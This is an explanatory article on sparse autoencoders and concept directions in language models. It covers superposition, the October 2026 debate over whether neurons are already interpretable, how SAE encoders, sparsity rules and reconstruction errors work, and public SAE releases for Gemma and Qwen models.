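# Sparse autoencoders and concept directions in language models

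## Activation vectors, directions and the case for a wider space

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number corresponds to a direction in the language model's own space, and researchers hope each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, use these directions to find where a concept sits in a model and to measure how strongly a text expresses it. Some also use them to decide whether the concept is present at all. The method relies on some geometry and on a hypothesis about how models store concepts, part of which was publicly attacked in October 2026.

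### The activation vector and its geometry

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation vector*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation vector has 4,096 entries.

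Researchers mostly read activation vectors from the *residual stream*, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on one token at a time. Each block computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The residual stream after layer 16 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the first 16 layers added.

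The MLP block is made of neurons, 14,336 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. Looking for concepts in the neurons is therefore different from looking for them in the residual stream.

Vectors with two entries are enough to show the few operations the geometry needs. The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so for (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The *length* of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the *cosine*, which here is 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions.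 A cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles, or *orthogonal*, as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are. Length affects the dot product but not the cosine. Stretching (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles its dot product with (3, 4) to 48, but the cosine stays at 0.96. An activation vector can therefore have a high dot product with a direction just because the vector is long.

A *hyperplane* consists of all the points whose dot product with a fixed vector w equals a fixed number t. The direction w and the threshold t together divide the space in two. In two dimensions the hyperplane is a line, in three a plane, and in 4,096 a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and t = 2, the point (3, 4) has dot product 5 with w and so lies 3 units beyond the hyperplane, while (1, 1) has dot product 1.4 and lies 0.6 units short of it.

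### Concepts as directions

Early evidence that directions are related to meaning came from arithmetic on word vectors. Lee (2024) explains in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives a vector for Rome. This would make sense if the vector for Paris were roughly the sum of a vector for being a capital and a vector for France, because subtracting France would leave the vector for being a capital.

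The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from such cases. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the distance along the direction gives the concept's strength, and that the contributions of different concepts add up. In symbols, an activation vector x is approximately

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a concept's direction, each f says how much of the concept is there, and b is a constant offset. Interventions give better support than the word arithmetic, because they test whether the model uses the direction. Lee describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added a "Golden Gate Bridge" vector to Claude's internal representation of every word, after which the chatbot worked the bridge into whatever it was asked about. Successes of this sort do not establish the hypothesis for everything a model represents, and some concepts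 appear to form curves instead.

Two common methods find a concept's direction from labelled examples. The *difference of means* is the average activation vector with the concept minus the average without it. If the vectors with the concept are (4, 1) and (6, 3), and those without it are (1, 2) and (3, 0), the averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), and the direction is (3, 1). A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on the same labelled vectors. Training adjusts weights w and a bias b to make w · x + b positive when the activation vector x comes from an example with the concept, and negative otherwise. The usual method, logistic regression, converts this score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w · x + b)), and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The weights are the direction, and the hyperplane w · x + b = 0 divides the two classes.

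The two directions can differ a good deal, because the difference of means describes how the concept shifts the model's state on average, while the probe's direction is the best for telling the classes apart. Suppose a concept raises two entries of the vector by 1 each, but the second entry also fluctuates ten times as widely as the first for unrelated reasons. The difference of means is (1, 1). A well-trained probe would give the noisy entry almost no weight, so its direction would be near (1, 0.01), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with the difference of means.

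Both methods require someone to first think of a concept and collect examples of it. Researchers who want to discover which concepts a model has need a different starting point, and the obvious one is the model's neurons.

### More concepts than dimensions

Neurons looked like a poor guide to what a model represents. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called *polysemantic*, and researchers found such neurons in language models too.

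The leading explanation was *superposition*. A network with more concepts to store than neurons could give each concept a direction that runs across many neurons, and let the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons carrying five concepts, which can be pictured as five arrows of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. Neighbouring arrows have a cosine of 0.31 and non-neighbouring arrows −0.81. When one concept is active at strength 1, the dot product with its own arrow is 1 and with any other at most 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies it. When two concepts at non-neighbouring corners are active together at that strength, their sum has a dot product of only 0.19 with each of their own arrows but 0.62 with the arrow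 between them, so the threshold misses both and picks out a concept that is absent. In Astral Codex Ten's version, "dog" plus "heart" may come out as "apple". The scheme therefore works only if concepts are seldom active together.

Random directions usually overlap less in a high-dimensional space than in two dimensions. Given two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. That distribution is symmetric around zero, so each entry averages zero. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.71 for n = 2 and 1/64, or about 0.016, for n = 4,096. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are thus almost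 always nearly orthogonal.

At most n directions can be exactly orthogonal in n dimensions, but far more can fit if small deviations from orthogonality are allowed. The probability that the cosine between two random directions exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−nε²/2), so at least about e^(nε²/4) directions can fit with every pairwise cosine below ε in absolute value. In 4,096 dimensions, this gives at least about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2.

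Small overlaps still add up. If k other concepts are active at strength 1 along random directions in n dimensions, the error in reading off any one concept has a standard deviation of about √(k/n). With 100 active concepts in 4,096 dimensions that is 0.16, which is tolerable against a signal of 1. With 1,000 it is 0.49. So the space has room for many concepts, but a model can use that room only if few of them are active on any one token.

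If a model keeps 50,000 concepts in 4,096 numbers, no choice of 4,096 axes can give each concept its own axis. That requires a wider space, such as a list of 50,000 entries. An SAE tries to learn such a list, relying on the sparsity just described to find the right one among the many that would fit.

The idea is older than language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding. They learned a dictionary of elements that could be combined a few at a time to rebuild patches of natural photographs, and the elements came out as small oriented edges, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2018 and found that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" lies close to a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022),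 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to squeeze artificial features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often active, but when features were rare they stored more of them than there were dimensions, sometimes in exactly the pentagon above. The experiment showed that networks can learn superposition. Researchers could only infer that large language models do the same, but much of the field had accepted this by 2023, when two groups trained SAEs on language models.

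### The dispute of October 2026

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron a textbook example. When he looked again at the images that excite the neuron, he saw a V shape common to a pointed face and the front of a car. V-shaped flames also excite it and rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Cammarata also abandoned the example used to introduce superposition in 2020, a circuit in which a car feature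 seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of the kind.

Stronger evidence comes from retraining. Cammarata rebuilt InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If the superposition account were right, the small networks should instead have combined unrelated concepts in the same neurons. This counts against superposition in this model, though Cammarata himself judged what was "easy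 to interpret", and a 2014 image model is quite different from a modern chatbot.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the final neuron would think it responded to an arbitrary mixture.

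Cammarata's figures for language models are preliminary. A neuron's activation in these models can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the estimate depends on how much weak activations count and on what qualifies as "one thing", and asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

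Press accounts compare the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that his own project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. For that same model, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate of about 70%, from a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. Better tools, a more generous standard, or both may explain it.

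Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK quotes him. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This objection has some merit. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* reproduces a passage in which Cammarata has come to think of a neuron less as a noun than as a gate, and with enough freedom to redescribe what passes through a gate, one can find a common theme in nearly any list. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding the whole, since the same neuron may play a different role in combination with others.

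Others were blunter. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because researchers could label most neurons correctly and still not know how millions of them together produce an answer.

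Generous rewording is less likely to rescue a description of a neuron if the description must predict the neuron's behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, which Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model given the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since random text seldom resembles those passages. Simulating a neuron token by token at high activations was harder, and the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations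 on each pass, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, checked the sparsity result by allowing 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting how many neurons each had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Anyone tracing a single prediction has to deal with the number. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the separate claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but plans to.

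In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused on what a neuron adds rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single function, even though it is polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

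### What the dispute changes for sparse autoencoders

The case for using an SAE depends heavily on where in the model it is trained. In 2023, the Anthropic group trained theirs on the MLP neurons of a small one-layer model because those neurons seemed unreadable. If Cammarata is right about large models, that reason largely disappears, since researchers could study the neurons directly without training a second network and introducing its errors. He concedes that a decomposition such as an SAE may be the only option if networks really are knotted.

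The residual stream is different, because all 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons write into the same 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had a single meaning, their output vectors could not all be orthogonal. Many neurons may write nearly the same thing, so there could be far fewer distinct concepts than neurons, but there would have to be more than a hundred times fewer for every concept to have its own orthogonal direction. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) similarly expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. She offers this as her current belief, and only for networks close to full capacity.

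On that view, the case for a wider space still holds where most SAEs are now applied, although the neurons' own output vectors become a competing dictionary that needs no training. Clean neurons would not by themselves supply a direction for every concept, either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons mostly represent related things.

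## How a sparse autoencoder widens an activation vector

An SAE's *encoder* turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, the *code*, and its *decoder* rebuilds the activation vector from the code. Each entry of the code is a *latent*, and a latent is *active* when its value is above zero. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a collection of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on its own models. One of them takes the 4,096-entry activation vectors of Qwen3-8B and produces codes with about 65,000 entries, at most 50 of them active. Each code is 16 times as long as the activation vector, a ratio researchers call the *expansion factor*.

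### One pass, step by step

The SAE first centres the activation vector x by subtracting a learned offset, b_dec. Activation vectors tend to cluster some way from the origin, and centring spares the latents from having to describe what nearly all tokens have in common. The encoder then computes a score for each latent:

z = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

W_enc is a table of weights with one row per latent, called that latent's *encoder direction*. A latent's score, the *pre-activation*, is the dot product of its encoder direction with the centred vector, plus its bias from b_enc. If the bias is negative, the latent needs a larger dot product to become active.

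Next, a sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero, which gives the code f = σ(z). The simplest rule, ReLU, replaces negative scores with zero and leaves the others alone. Finally, the decoder computes the reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here M is the number of latents, and dᵢ, a column of W_dec, is the *feature direction* of latent i. The feature directions form the SAE's *dictionary*. This formula has the same structure as the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds and training goes well, each dᵢ should be the direction of a concept and each fᵢ its strength. Inactive latents contribute nothing, so the Qwen3-8B SAE rebuilds 4,096 numbers by adding at most 50 vectors to the offset.

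Some descriptions leave out the centring step because it can be folded into the encoder bias after training. In *Gemma Scope 2*, which describes Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) centre the vectors during training and then change the encoder bias from b_enc to b_enc − W_enc b_dec, which gives the same output without a separate subtraction.

A latent's encoder direction and feature direction can differ. McDougall and colleagues initialize them as copies of each other, then let training change them separately. The feature direction has to match what the latent adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder direction has to distinguish the vectors that need the latent from those that don't. The two directions differ in much the same way as a difference of means and a linear probe.

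Training adjusts all the weights to make a *loss* as small as possible on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. S(f) measures how far the code is from sparse, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The first term alone would not lead to a useful dictionary. An SAE with 8,192 latents could rebuild any vector of 4,096 entries perfectly by giving each entry two latents, one for positive values and one for negative ones. Its feature directions would just be the original axes, and about 4,096 latents would be active on every token. The sparsity term gives that solution a high loss. If λ is too high, though, the SAE drops information needed for the reconstruction, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Neither term measures whether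 people can interpret the latents. Researchers hope that the latents that give sparse, accurate reconstructions will also be interpretable.

People who train SAEs usually keep every feature direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower a penalty on the size of the latents by shrinking them and lengthening the feature directions, without changing the reconstruction.

### Choosing which latents stay active

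Sparsity is usually reported as *L0*, the average number of active latents per token. Early SAEs for language models controlled it indirectly, by combining ReLU with an *L1 penalty*, which is λ times the sum of the latents' values. This penalty is easy to train with, but it causes *shrinkage*: it understates strong latents as it removes weak ones. Suppose a concept is present at strength a along a feature direction of length 1, its latent has value f, and nothing else is active. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8, 0.5 becomes 0.3, and 0.1 becomes 0.

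More recent rules select the active latents separately from estimating how active they are. *TopK*, which OpenAI researchers applied to language models in 2024, keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k, so it needs no penalty. But it gives a comma as many active latents as a dense technical term. *BatchTopK* instead keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, with an average of k per token, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

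*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. The penalty is usually on the number of active latents, so it does not shrink their values. Because the number of active latents changes in jumps, it has no slope that gradient-based training can use, so trainers substitute an approximate slope near the threshold. McDougall and colleagues also penalise the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, which lets them choose L0 in advance.

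The table applies the four rules to invented scores for four latents on two tokens.

| Rule | Token A: 3.0, 1.4, 0.9, −0.5 | Token B: 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, −1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.0, 1.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

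With BatchTopK, whether a latent is active on a token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, researchers can remove this dependence by choosing a fixed threshold for each latent that gives roughly the same results, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives at trading accuracy against sparsity, but researchers have not settled on it, and the Qwen team used TopK.

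Reconstructions under the newer rules are still shorter than the original vectors. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that reconstructions from the JumpReLU SAEs in Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) were about 10% too short. We should expect some shortfall even without shrinkage, because the best approximation to a vector from a limited set of directions is its projection onto them, and a projection is never longer than the original vector.

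### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows where a one-step encoder goes wrong. Take three feature directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three vectors add up to zero, and each pair has a dot product of −0.5. In this example, the encoder directions equal the feature directions, all the biases are zero, and the encoder uses ReLU.

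If the input is 2d₁, meaning only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the scores are (2, −1, −1). The two negative scores come from the overlaps between d₁ and the other directions. ReLU sets them to zero, giving the code (2, 0, 0), so the decoder returns 2d₁ exactly.

If the input is d₁ + d₂, the first score is d₁ · d₁ + d₁ · d₂ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The second is also 0.5 and the third is −1, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The SAE identifies the right two concepts but gives each half its true strength, so the reconstruction is half the size of the input. This error is interference. Each concept's negative overlap with the other lowers its score, and positive overlaps would make the scores too high. Changing the sparsity rule does not help here, because TopK with k = 2 gives the same code and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.6 misses both concepts.

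The same dictionary has a better code, (1, 1, 0), which rebuilds the input exactly with the same two latents. The code (2, 2, 1) and infinitely many others also rebuild it exactly, because adding the same amount to all three latents adds a multiple of d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. Of these codes, (1, 1, 0) is the sparsest one allowed. The code (0, 0, −1) would be sparser, but latents cannot be negative.

An iterative method can find (1, 1, 0) by repeatedly applying the encoder to the reconstruction error. After the first pass the error is half the input, so its scores are (0.25, 0.25, −0.5). Adding these to the code and applying ReLU gives (0.75, 0.75, 0). The next pass gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and each further pass halves the remaining error. An SAE stops after the first pass, which takes much less compute when there are billions of tokens to process.

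Researchers call the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code the *amortisation gap*, because the SAE spreads, or amortises, the work of finding codes over its training instead of solving a new problem for each vector. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every vector.

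In the three-direction example, no amount of training would be enough. Latent 1 should equal 1 for each of the inputs d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, so adding d₂ or d₃ must not change its score. Its encoder direction must therefore have a dot product of zero with both d₂ and d₃. But d₁ = −(d₂ + d₃), so its dot product with d₁ would also be zero, and the score of 1 would have to come entirely from the bias. Latent 1 would then also equal 1 for the input d₂, where the first concept is absent.

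*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this result and also illustrates it with three concepts in two dimensions. If there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more concepts can be active together, an encoder made of one linear step and one simple nonlinear step must have a gap, even where an ideal method could recover every concept. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. The example's overlap of −0.5 is far larger in magnitude than the 0.016 typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the effect should be smaller in a language model.

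Tests on real models have found gaps of different sizes, probably because they used different kinds of dictionary. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of several SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with gradient pursuit, an iterative method, while keeping the dictionaries and the number of active latents fixed. This reduced the *unexplained variance* by only 3–5%. Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average vector.

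*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports larger gains for SAEs that save storage by allowing only a few non-zero entries in each feature direction. With seven such entries per direction, an iterative method produced reconstructions that preserved more of the language model's performance when they replaced the original vectors. The improvement was 7.3 percentage points on Qwen2.5-3B and 11.8 on Llama-3.2-1B. The gap was largest for the most heavily compressed dictionaries. This may be because their directions interfere more with each other, since two directions with seven non-zero entries of equal size have a cosine of about 0.14 in absolute value if they overlap in just one position.

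Better encoders cannot correct a bad dictionary, however. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, generated artificial data from known concepts and tested whether SAEs could recover them in combinations absent from the training data. Iterative inference recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true directions, but not when it used the directions the SAEs had learned, because many of those were substantially wrong. For anyone who wants to use a feature direction as the direction of a concept, wrong directions are a more serious problem than scores that are somewhat too low. This result comes from artificial data, though, and nobody has a list of the true directions in a language model to compare with.

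### What the extra dimensions add

The code has more dimensions than the activation vector, but it contains nothing that was not in the vector, because the SAE computes it from the vector alone. The scores also don't fill the higher-dimensional space. In the example, the scores (2, −1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5, −1) both add up to zero, as do the scores for every other input, so they all lie on a plane within the three-dimensional space. Likewise, each set of 65,000 scores from the Qwen3-8B SAE lies on a flat surface of at most 4,096 dimensions, and only the sparsity rule takes the code off that surface.

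Each of the 65,000 feature directions is a list of 4,096 numbers, like an activation vector, so it belongs to the original space rather than the wider one. Researchers can therefore take the cosine between a feature direction and an activation vector, or add a feature direction to the residual stream to change what the model does.

The wider space adds room for a separate entry for each concept, and a nonlinear step works out which entries to use. Formulas from Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest how much this step can matter. If a model has a million concepts and 100 are active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000. The 4,096 dimensions of a typical model fall between the two. These figures leave out unknown constant factors, so they show at most that the requirements differ by a wide margin. The nonlinear figure also applies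 only to the best nonlinear methods, which do not include a one-step encoder.

The code usually contains less information than the activation vector. In the example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.3) both produce the code (1, 0, 0), because the second and third scores are negative for both. The decoder returns (1, 0) in either case, so the 0.3 is lost. In the Qwen3-8B SAE, 50 values and their positions represent 4,096 numbers. This works only to the extent that the activation vector is a sum of a few dictionary directions.

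### What the reconstruction leaves out

Reconstruction errors would be fairly harmless if they were random noise, and a wider dictionary would remove them if they were only concepts it did not yet include. Engels and colleagues tested what the errors contain, using about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they found the linear map that best predicted the error from the original activation vector.

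The errors were partly predictable. Depending on the SAE, a linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a linear function predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's size. Wide SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. Shrinkage could not explain the linear part, because the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation vector, while pure shrinkage would give a cosine close to 1. Engels and colleagues conclude that an SAE mostly fails to learn large regions of the space.

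The remainder, called *nonlinear error*, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the SAEs became wider at a fixed L0, while the linearly predictable part shrank. In some other layers, nonlinear error fell a little. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small, but they fit the view that nonlinear error contains fewer concepts that still lack a latent, in which case a wider dictionary will not remove this error.

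Interference in the encoder would produce this sort of error. In the three-direction example, the error is zero for d₁ and d₂, so a linear map that predicts both correctly must also predict zero for d₁ + d₂, but the actual error is half the input. If interference were the main cause, however, a better encoder should have removed much of the nonlinear error, and gradient pursuit left it almost unchanged. Another possible cause is concepts that do not form single directions. Engels and colleagues do not identify the cause, and their term "nonlinear error" means only the error that their linear map could not predict.

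When Engels and colleagues replaced the original vectors in Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions, both kinds of error made the model's predictions worse, each roughly in proportion to its size. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the model may be using information that is missing from the code.

### The size of real dictionaries

Dictionaries grew quickly at first. In 2023 the Anthropic group focused mostly on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the 512 neurons of its one-layer model, an expansion factor of eight. A year later Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Not all of the added latents were useful. About 65%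 of those in the largest SAE were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Also in 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When its researchers replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computation. This comparison shows the effect of the reconstruction errors more clearly than a percentage of variance does.

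Later public releases have much narrower dictionaries but cover many more layers and models. Besides the Google and Qwen collections, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions.

| Release | Models | Latents per SAE | L0 | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Five Gemma 3 models, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 or 256,000 at every layer; up to 1 million at four layers | Targets from 10 to 150 | JumpReLU |
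| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 at every layer | 50 or 100 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 16,000 or 65,000 for the 1.7B model | 80 or 160 for the 1.7B model | JumpReLU |

The encoder and decoder of the Qwen3-8B SAE each have about 65,000 × 4,096 weights, or roughly 540 million together. A set of SAEs for all 36 layers has more than 19 billion weights, over twice as many as the language model. Expansion factors in *Qwen-Scope* are 16 or 64. In Gemma Scope 2, they reach about 1,600 for the smallest model, where an SAE has a million latents and the activation vectors have 640 entries. For the largest model, whose activation vectors have 5,376 entries, the same number of latents gives an expansion factor of about 195.

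The newer releases also reduced two kinds of unhelpful latent. The Qwen team added a loss term that discourages dead latents, and reports that almost all of its SAEs had hardly any left. McDougall and colleagues penalised latents that are active too often, and found that a strong enough penalty could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

Reconstruction quality depends heavily on the SAE's settings and on the measure used. McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries and a higher L0 gave better reconstructions of Gemma 3 activations without much effect on how interpretable the latents were. In He and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained, but replacing the original vectors with reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions. An SAE can therefore preserve more of the information the model uses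 with almost no change in variance explained.

The two groups also disagree about where SAEs do the most damage. Google's group found it was the residual stream in Gemma 3, even though the unexplained variance there was similar to that at the attention and MLP outputs, while He and colleagues found it was the attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B. The difference may come from the models or from where the groups measured attention outputs, since Google's group took them before the block's final linear transformation and He and colleagues took them after it.

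Quality figures may also overstate how well SAEs handle unusual tokens. McDougall and colleagues exclude special tokens, such as those that mark the start and end of a text, from their averages. The Qwen team trained its SAEs without extremely long activation vectors, most of which came from the first token of a sequence, so these SAEs may do badly on that token. In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the notes for one set of its SAEs, Google recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for ordinary use. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to agree on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

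## Finding the feature that stands for a concept

Training an SAE doesn't reveal what its latents mean. Someone who wants to know where Qwen3-8B represents sarcasm, for example, starts with about 65,000 unlabeled latents. They can describe every latent and search the descriptions for sarcasm, or they can collect sarcastic and sincere texts and look for latents that respond differently to the two. Candidates from either search need testing, because a latent can seem to track sarcasm in the texts used to find it and still respond to something else.

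### Describing every latent

To describe the latents, researchers run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, and store the passages on which each latent is most active. A second language model reads each latent's passages and writes a short description of what they share. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for SmolLM2, a small open model. They processed 1.7 million sentences and kept the 16 passages that most strongly activated each of 36,864 latents, with the active token marked. GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions. According to these descriptions, one latent responds to keyboard keys and shortcuts such as Ctrl and Alt. Another responds to file extensions, command-line keywords, abbreviations, and words such as "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", which have no obvious concept in common.

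Users can search the descriptions by meaning rather than by exact words with an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The search often returns too many results. At least six of the latents that Marcílio-Jr and Eler list have descriptions about arrows, bullets and other symbols that mark menus and lists, probably in part because SAEs tend to split one concept among several latents. For users who don't know what to search for, Marcílio-Jr and Eler built an interactive map that groups similar descriptions at several levels of detail.

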